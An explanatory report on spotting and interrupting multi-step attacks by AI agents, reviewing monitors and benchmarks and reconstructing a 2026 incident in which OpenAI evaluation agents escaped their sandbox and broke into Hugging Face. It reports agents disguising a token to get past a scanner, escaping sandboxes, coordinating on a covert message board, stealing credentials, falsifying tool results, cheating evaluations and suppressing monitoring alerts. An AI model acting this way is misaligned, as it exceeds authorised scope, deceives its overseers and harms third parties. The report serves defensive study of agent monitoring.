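# Detecting and interrupting multi-step malicious behaviour by AI agents within a session

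## What is a multi-step attack by an AI agent, and why do checks on single actions miss it?

A multi-step attack by an AI agent is a series of actions that together cause harm or cross a limit, even though each action may look like ordinary work on its own. For example, an agent might list the files on a machine, read one, find a password in it, use the password to log in to another system, and copy data out. System administrators routinely do all of these things. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls such attacks emergent because the harm arises from the combination of authorised actions. Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from computer security, which dealt with staged intrusions long before AI agents existed. Its methods need some adjustment because a conventional intruder has to break in, while an agent usually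 already has an account, a set of tools and a task.

### The basic terms

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to work towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. Chu's definition also requires that it keep state over several turns and that its actions change its environment. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers are text that somebody can ignore, an agent can take harmful actions such as deleting a database.

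Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why last night's sales report failed. The model produces only text, so it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, to read the error log, and the software around the model reads the file and returns its contents. A session is the whole run, from the company's instruction to the agent's final answer, including any processes and sub-agents (further agents that handle part of the work) that the agent starts. An event is one recorded action or result, such as the agent reading the error log or the database refusing a login. The trace is the stored record of all the session's events, with times and identifiers. Investigators use the trace to reconstruct the trajectory, which is the ordered sequence of decisions and actions. In this example, the agent read the log, tried the database, was refused and looked for another login.

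Scope means the systems, data and actions that the company has authorised the agent to use for its task. For the failed report, it might cover the error log and read access to the sales database. Scope often differs from technical permission. If someone has left a payroll password in a shared folder, the agent can open the payroll system, but doing so is still out of scope. The same action can therefore be harmless in one session and an intrusion in another. Snowflake, a data-platform company, ran its own detector for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions of staff who attack systems to test them. The detector found potentially risky activity for every participant, but raised no alerts once it took the authorised scope of the tests into account. Snowflake was reporting on its own product, but the pattern is plausible because testers and intruders run many of the same commands.

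A monitor is a program or model, separate from the agent, that examines the agent's events and can raise an alert or intervene. In the sales example, it could be a program that checks commands against a short list of forbidden ones, or a second language model that reads the trace as it grows. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the term "guard model" for an auxiliary safety model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without altering that model. Guard models such as Llama Guard read a prompt or a response and return a verdict. More recent ones read an agent's trajectory.

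### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

Harmful conduct by an agent can start with the user, with a third party or with the agent's own handling of a legitimate task.

In misuse, the user directs the harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out an espionage campaign that compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) notes that the attackers broke the operation into phases and subtasks and spread it over many interactions.

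In hijacking, which security researchers usually call prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them while working on the user's legitimate request. Chu gives the example of a malicious tool server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions, so that the agent sends out sensitive data while appearing to use an ordinary service.

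Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds a legitimate task on its own, without a malicious human involved. In Snowflake's example, an administrative agent investigating a service outage goes beyond the approved diagnostics and tries to exploit another system without authorisation.

The distinction matters most after detection, because the remedy depends on whether the user is the culprit, the victim or a bystander. While the session runs, the three cases can be hard to tell apart. A trace in which an agent reads a stored password and logs in to a new machine looks much the same whether the agent was following a user's request, following instructions in a planted document or acting unprompted. A monitor can often detect that the login was out of scope well before anyone knows why it happened.

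For that reason, "malicious" here describes a series of actions that does unauthorised harm, or would do so if it continued, regardless of the agent's motives or whether it has any. Guru and colleagues face a similar problem with human users. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero. An inexperienced user who produces a working exploit by accident, with no bad intent, would then score zero. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, so the case still counts as a risk. Designers of detectors for agents have the same reason not to require intent.

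### The stages of an attack

The usual way to describe an intrusion in stages goes back to Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin and objected to responding only after a break-in had succeeded. They took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven ordered phases. The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a deliverable file (weaponization), sends it (delivery), gets the code to run (exploitation), installs a back door (installation), opens a channel to the compromised machine (command and control), and only then pursues the goal of the intrusion (actions on objectives). Privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions, has no phase of its own. Moving from machine to machine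 and carrying data out both fall under the last phase.

MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a catalogue of intruders' behaviour called ATT&CK, which makes finer distinctions. Its "tactics" describe why an intruder does something and its "techniques" describe how. The current version for company networks, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics. Older texts list 14 because they predate MITRE's April 2026 update, which split the tactic "defense evasion" in two. The table gives the five stages that matter most here and shows how each might look in an agent's session.

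| Stage | The intruder's aim, after MITRE | A possible event in an agent's session | A harmless reading of the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | The agent searches public documentation on a system | It is learning how the project works |
| First access | Get into the network | The agent logs in with an account it has found | Someone provided the account for the task |
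| Privilege escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | The agent switches to an administrator role | The repair needs administrator rights |
| Lateral movement | Move through the environment | The agent opens a connection to a second machine | The missing data sit on that machine |
| Exfiltration | Steal data | The agent uploads a file to an outside service | It is delivering its results |

ATT&CK also has separate tactics for credential access, which is the theft of account names and passwords, and for discovery, in which an intruder who is already inside finds out what is there. Both are common in reports of agents that misbehave.

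The kill chain fits agents poorly. An overreaching agent starts inside the network, with a login that its operator supplied, so it skips delivery and installation. Command and control also changes because an agent chooses its own commands, whereas Hutchins and colleagues observed that the malware of their day needed a person to type them once the channel was open. After a refusal, an agent may return to discovery and start again, several times in an hour. It can also start sub-agents that work on different stages at once, and many agents may pursue one target together, as they did in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ATT&CK fits agents better because its tactics, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, have no fixed order and may not all occur in a single intrusion.

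Counting stages does not identify the dangerous cases. Guru and colleagues mapped the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 stood out because it had an agent chain the stages together and decide what to do next. Lateral movement was the best single marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used the model for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all accounts. These figures cover only actors whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could reconstruct in detail, and Anthropic devised the risk score itself. Still, they suggest that a list of techniques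 leaves out useful information about how the techniques are connected. The version of MITRE ATT&CK that Guru and colleagues used had no identifier for autonomous chaining. In October, MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or are enabled by it, so the gap may have narrowed.

### What one action leaves out

*STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) gives an example that needs no security knowledge to follow. A user asks an agent to compress a patent application into an archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains everything. Finally, the user asks it to clear out all archives, saying they are mostly old downloads, and the agent deletes the only remaining copy of the application.

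Consider what a check could do if it received these calls one at a time. Companies compress files, delete originals that they have compressed and clear out old archives, and they want an agent to be able to do all of it. A check computes a verdict f(a) from an action a. Harm depends on the sequence (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). If every action in the harmful sequence also occurs in some harmless session that the check has to let through, then f permits each of them, and the harmful sequence goes through as well. Forbidding one of the calls would save the document and also stop the ordinary work. Better judgement does not help, because the fact that decides the matter, that the archive now holds the last copy, is missing from the call. (The formal theory of what rules can enforce comes in a later section.)

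Checking the current state of the system partly solves this problem. A check that looked up the state of the storage could find that no other copy exists, without any memory of the actions that led to this. Many dangerous combinations of actions leave such traces, but others do not. For example, the state of a file server does not show that the agent was refused access to a different server an hour earlier.

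Li and colleagues built 483 attacks of this type, with chains of two to six calls, and report that the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against eight agents. This rate measures how often the agents went along with the requests, not how often a separate monitor would miss them. The testers also wrote the earlier part of each conversation themselves, so the agent saw a history in which it appeared to have already cooperated. They knew every tool and file in advance, and attackers without this knowledge did substantially worse.

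The benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues bears more directly on monitors. It contains 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft or tampering with audit records, and represents each as a graph of steps and the dependencies between them. A language model then splits each task into subtasks, six on average. To confirm that the subtasks were harmless in isolation, the team showed every subtask to three guard models and withheld the overall task and the neighbouring steps. The guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks as benign, and by that standard their answers were mostly correct. A stronger model given the same input would have no more information to use. The most advanced agents in the study mostly refused the whole tasks but seldom refused the parts.

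Hand-written rules have the same weakness. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec, which checks individual tool calls against such rules, does not fire on attacks of this kind because each call can satisfy its rule. Li and colleagues point out that lists of who may access what also evaluate calls one by one.

A check needs some history to detect a multi-step attack, but history alone is not enough. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard that reads the context as well as the next tool call before the call runs. In a breakdown of its errors, missed malicious intent made up 19.8% of one group, and risk spread over several steps made up another 17.5%. The guard had the earlier steps in its input but failed to connect them. *TRACE* (2026) describes three patterns that make this hard in long sessions. Evidence may be compositional,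 with signals that are meaningful only in combination; delayed, with an early event that becomes suspicious much later; or sparse, with a few relevant events among many irrelevant ones.

### Two failures at OpenAI

Attacks that researchers design are limited as evidence because somebody set out to make them work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports two cases of overreach that nobody set out to produce. Both involve an internal model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods, and which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

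In one case, OpenAI was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the contest's public GitHub repository. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent access to outside systems. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method. Several later record submissions cite it, including one by another company's model that had read the pull request and adopted the method.

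Contestants normally submit results to that repository, so the final action looks ordinary to a check without access to the instruction to use Slack. The sandbox had the right rule, and it held for most of an hour. An hour of attempts to get out is strong evidence of where a session is heading, but this kind of barrier judges each attempt separately and makes no use of that evidence.

In the other case, OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the servers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get round the scanner.

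Here a check on single actions blocked the first attempt but missed the second, because it looked for the form of a credential and that form had changed. Anyone who read the block and the altered attempt together would have had little doubt about what was going on. The model's frankness made the case even easier to recognise, but a monitor cannot count on such frankness.

According to OpenAI, its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit of this sort, which explains why such controls had seemed adequate until then. If an agent gives up when blocked, blocking an action is nearly the same as stopping the attack, but an agent that keeps trying can continue the attack after a block. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The two cases show that this kind of failure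 occurs outside designed tests, but not how often, because OpenAI's post doesn't say how many sessions ran without trouble.

### The case for checking single actions

The simpler checks are still necessary. A rule that forbids an agent to write outside one folder produces the same result every time. An engineer can test it before deployment, it works without a language model, and it blocks a forbidden write before the file changes. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) criticizes guardrails on prompts and responses because harm may emerge only from a sequence of steps, but it also says that developers can update these guardrails without changing the model.

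In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard that examines each tool call before it runs and gives the agent feedback cut harmful calls by up to 65% on average, while success on ordinary tasks held steady or rose by about a tenth. This guard, like the one in *StepGuard*, also reads the log of the interaction so far, so the result doesn't show how well a guard would work if it read only single actions. "Step-level" in such work means that the guard acts before every call, however much it reads. The argument about missing information applies only to guards that read a single action.

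The better argument for single-action controls is that an agent with no tool for sending data out cannot exfiltrate data through its tools, however it arranges the steps. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) includes a test of this idea on the travel tasks in AgentDojo, a suite of tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, a filter that limited the available tools reduced the success rate of attacks from 90% to 10%. The agent completed 70% of harmless tasks without the filter and 75% with it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and travel booking is a narrow field where it is fairly clear in advance which tools a task needs.

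Tighter limits can also block harmless work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests rules on tool calls that its developers verified with a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs. In one set of its results, the success rate of direct attacks fell to 0% in travel, finance and legal work, but so did the success rate on harmless tasks. Success on harmless tasks was 0.3% in medical work, 3% in file-system work and 29% in customer service. Nobody would deploy a guard that blocks almost everything, even if it stops attacks. Attacks that work through the agent's written answer alone, with no tool call to inspect, fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

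Hutchins and colleagues argued that one successful countermeasure breaks an attack chain, because an intruder has to get through every phase. This principle is sound for a single chain and seems to favour the simple controls. But when several routes lead to the same goal, a block protects the goal only if it lies on all of them, or if further blocks close the remaining routes. Removing the agent's only route to the outside world meets that condition. The scanner at OpenAI did not, because it covered one form of the credential and the model found another. Much of the disagreement about single-action checks is about how completely a defender can list the routes in advance. A defender has a good chance of doing so for an agent with four booking tools, but an agent that can write and run its own code has far more routes than anyone will list.

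### What a check on the sequence adds

A check on the whole sequence can use information that fixed limits discard, especially the record of refused actions. Hutchins and colleagues regarded any repetition by an intruder as a liability that defenders should exploit, and a persistent agent repeats itself often. Each failed attempt is harmless in itself and helps the defender anticipate the next one. A monitor that keeps earlier events can also compare an instruction such as "post only to Slack" with an action an hour later, or detect that the password in a login came from a file unrelated to the task. It can then pause the whole session, while a rule on single calls can only refuse them one at a time.

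Such a check has to run during the session to be useful. *PASTABench* (2026) finds that existing methods that examine steps in isolation miss risk that builds up, while those that examine the whole trajectory usually produce a result only after it ends. In the NanoGPT case, a result at that point would have been accurate but too late, because the method was already public. The natural design is to check each consequential action before it runs, taking into account what led up to it.

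Checking a whole sequence of actions takes time. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* compares two methods on one machine. A monitor that simulates several possible futures before each step added about 6.7 seconds, more than the 3.9 seconds the agent needed for the step itself. The paper's own method, which reuses the agent's internal activations, added between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds. The simulating monitor was rebuilt from standard parts because the original models were unavailable, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of the paper's method. Even so, the results suggest that checking the sequence need not be slow. An operator can also reserve the slower methods for actions that are hard to undo, where a wait of several seconds matters little, and leave routine file reads to fixed rules.

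## What did the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show?

The intrusion showed that an organisation can notice several parts of a multi-step attack and still miss the attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, collected other people's credentials and took control of part of Hugging Face's production systems. In the seven weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the same internal service three times, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

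Three accounts cover most of what is known. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour.

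### An evaluation with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It relied instead on a sandbox without direct internet access.

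The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, which fetched packages from outside for them. Many agents shared one credential for it. Artifactory therefore connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and it also had a route to the internet.

Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the internal research model behind most of the intrusion to be unusually persistent. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for another way, and Artifactory was one of the few things it could reach.

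### The warnings from May to early July

The behaviour began in training, some weeks before the ExploitGym runs. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it could not open them. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them through server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider get a server to make requests for them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later an agent on a different task, also missing a file, wrote a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential allowed them to write there, so they did not need a security flaw.

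By 26 May agents had made the forgery work and reached the internet, partly with information from this improvised message board. An internal team at OpenAI saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but OpenAI describes no response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the company began training its "highly persistent" model on 11 June with Artifactory still available.

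That model therefore learned in an environment that sometimes rewarded such tricks. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular time stamp but had no tool for setting the time. It discovered that its browser ran with full privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning, it found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI did this review after the intrusion, too late for the trend to serve as a warning.

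On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens (strings that work like passwords). They used it to turn their ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They then created their own administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the service.

The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search across a network for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

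This decision is more understandable given that a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking, so a port sweep may have seemed like a normal part of the test. But the agents' task was to exploit a particular program other than Artifactory, and the responders knew enough to see that the activity was out of scope. They apparently didn't know that the agents had held administrator access since the day before.

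The agents' traffic then grew until Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders this time found the unauthorised account, the plugins and other changes, and concluded that somebody had administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt installation was running early on 6 July, with the vulnerable paths blocked and the shared credential no longer included in new research workloads. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

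This repaired the broken service quickly and fairly thoroughly but did little about the agents. The evaluation still contained impossible tasks, the model was as persistent as before, and agents still got their software from Artifactory. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know of the message board or did not understand what it meant, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

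### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory went live. They first visited an open-source project's public bug tracker, which did no harm. By that evening, they had also used a different method to set up a new message board in Artifactory.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. It then got out through Artifactory, much as the model in the earlier OpenAI case had got round the scanner. Other agents ran code outside OpenAI's network by taking over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. They also used a leaked credential to store files outside the network, in an account at a company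 that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 valid access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users and let anyone who held them upload material. The agent posted them to the message board, where agents in other runs could get them.

The break-in began on 11 July. At 04:38 UTC a specially made dataset caused one of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process uploaded data, to disclose its configuration, including production credentials. Within half an hour the credentials were on the message board too. At 16:07 an agent exploited a different type of weakness, template injection, in which a program runs text that it should only display or store. This allowed an agent to execute its own commands inside Hugging Face for the first time.

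The agents went from that single worker to administrative access over several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. Just before midnight, an agent used the worker's credential to read a secret belonging to the tool that controls access to Hugging Face's clusters. It could then list about 54 clusters, and it gained read-only administrator access to one. Early on 12 July, agents created pods, the units in which a cluster runs software, in two other clusters. One of those pods had access to the machine it ran on.

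The agents ran code on 41 workers, entered Hugging Face's private network and downloaded four private code repositories before the company shut them out on 13 July. They used each credential to reach a more powerful one, starting with ordinary users' tokens and ending with the keys to the company's infrastructure. Their pace was uneven. About 44% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

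### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

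In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but they joined anyway because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help other agents.

The accounts differ on what the agents were after. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face said it believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. OpenAI similarly describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but think most of them wanted information about the scorer rather than the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag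 for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face partly to learn about this check, but OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

The transcripts support this explanation more strongly. A detector designed only to catch theft of answer keys would therefore have targeted the wrong behaviour.

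Some critics reject the idea that the agents acted by themselves. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who says that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed its prompt. He is right about the safeguards, but the prompt told each agent to use only one specified weakness in one target, so attacking Hugging Face went against it. In the terms used earlier, this was overreach. It also had an element of hijacking, because many agents received assignments from other agents on the board and may have taken them for instructions.

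The figures are uncertain. METR's team had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, some of which the team caught late, and it expects that others remain. The team estimates that it had data on a little over 90% of the investigated agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though the team says that no information important to its conclusions was lost except where the text notes it.

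The inquiry's limited scope matters more for the question of detection. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own safeguards and response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before OpenAI published it. They give independent support for the number of agents and what those agents did, but OpenAI's own account is almost the only source for the history of the alerts inside the company.

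The defence is also harder to judge because the attack seems to have lost much of its force by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the leading coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them but don't know which. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had detected the attack and was responding to it. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later.

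### Discovery and containment

On 13 July, while other agents were still inside Hugging Face, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and stole the key it uses to sign tokens. They used the key to forge an administrator's credential. This was the second takeover of Artifactory in under three weeks, and OpenAI reports no alert about it at the time.

Hugging Face had meanwhile found the intrusion independently. It uses language models to sort through security signals, and it credits the discovery to correlating several of those signals. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents. A day later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

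OpenAI's own discovery began with an alert on Sunday 19 July about unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to Artifactory. The table shows the alert alongside what the agents did before responders began to stop the evaluation.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
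| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine on which Artifactory runs |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned task in the intended way |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The alert was correct, but five and a half hours passed before anyone acted on the runs themselves. Responders first had to work out that the requests came from an evaluation. During those hours, the agents went from making suspicious requests to controlling the underlying machine.

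A separate run on the same day used a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's then unreleased Astra. Its agents found key material and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. They used these to make a new administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted. They then gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and set up connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. These agents had not taken part in the original theft of the key, and stopping the earlier sessions or deleting the accounts made in them would not have prevented the later run's actions.

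In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. OpenAI reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

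Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face during this clean-up. They found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account and wrote to the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same Organization 1 account. Each company had only part of the evidence until this exchange, when the credentials and account that both had found linked their investigations.

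### The signals that nobody connected

A lack of signals was only a small part of OpenAI's problem before 11 July. A research team knew in May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Responders knew in June that agents were using Artifactory to get further into the network, and in July that somebody had taken it over. Anyone who knew all of this would have known that agents in separate runs were cooperating through a service they had compromised, but the available accounts do not show that any one person knew it all.

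How OpenAI classified the events probably contributed. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the case mainly as a security issue and only later as one of models resorting to unacceptable strategies when a task is hard. Security teams repair the flaws they find, as happened on 5 and 6 July. Someone studying the model would have wanted to know what it would try next, which became clear within two days.

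Staffing may also have been a factor, though no source confirms it. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, as did the height of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The missed warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether the port sweep stood out or was one of hundreds. That is a fair defence of the decision on 27 June. It is a weaker defence of the decision on 7 July, because OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had taken over an internal service when it restarted the same kind of evaluation with that service attached.

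OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, highlight its statement in the technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But OpenAI also attributes the agents' conduct in that report to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. California's attorney general disputes that it was unexpected. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The events of May and June support the state on this narrow point, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents pass messages and break out through Artifactory. However, staff could have foreseen that agents would misuse the service again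 without foreseeing a break-in at another company. No court has ruled on any of these questions yet.

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and that it had made 27 of them public. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, gives these figures, relaying NBC News. It also says that the agents opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face, a number that Hugging Face had left open in July. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If these figures are right, the Hugging Face case is the most serious known example of a fairly common problem, and most of the incidents have not been made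 public. The count is little guide to how serious the other incidents were.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, to training runs and evaluations. The monitor reads this reasoning together with the agent's actions. OpenAI claims that the present system, had it been running in July, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

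This is plausible for several reasons. The agents were very open in their reasoning, and one of them described the message board as a "covert mailbox among agents". OpenAI reports that the agents' observed attempts to tamper with their records never changed the logs that its monitors read. The behaviour also went on for days, so a monitor would have had many chances to notice it. Another OpenAI safeguard is a model that reviews tool calls needing special permission before they take effect. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on a set of transcripts from the incident, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

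The claim about paging is weaker evidence than that test because OpenAI does not describe the method behind it or the event that would have triggered the page. It is also unclear whether the page would have come before the agents found the 14 user tokens. A page more than a day before the breach would have come first if the breach began with the disclosure of credentials at 04:38 on 11 July, but could have come several hours after they found the tokens if it began with the first command at 16:07. In either case, the guaranteed warning is much shorter than the three days between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in.

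A monitor built after an incident also benefits from hindsight, which OpenAI acknowledges made it better at finding this type of behaviour in old records. Such a monitor may detect the known attack but miss the next one if it looks different. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, which is a serious omission in a hacking evaluation. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless sessions, staff would receive 200 false alarms, and they might soon treat them as the on-call staff treated the port sweep.

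Paging staff earlier would have helped only if somebody had acted on the page. OpenAI received a correct alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but let the run continue. After another alert on 19 July, it took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. The company has since adopted stricter rules on when staff must pause an activity. Whether an earlier page would have prevented the intrusion depends at least as much on those rules as on the monitor. Nobody outside OpenAI has tested the monitor and the rules together, and safeguards were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

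The estimate also assumes that the monitor would have kept working while the agents extended their access. By 19 July, agents had read the credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although there is no report that they used them to interfere with it. More recent evidence makes the assumption less certain. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

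## How are probing, escalation and credential misuse linked into one incident?

A monitor links events into one case by looking for something they share, such as a process, a password or a target. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but nobody put them together. Linking should be easier within a single session because one agent causes all the events. However, a session can produce thousands of events, and the monitor first has to pick out those that might belong to an attack. Three signals are especially useful, although all of them also occur in ordinary work: a refusal followed by another attempt, access that spreads beyond the agent's scope, and the use of a credential that nobody issued to the agent.

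### A refusal followed by another route

This signal requires at least two events in a trace. A system refuses a request, and soon afterwards the agent tries to get the same thing by another method. The refusal may be a "forbidden" response from a website, a failed login or a security program blocking a command.

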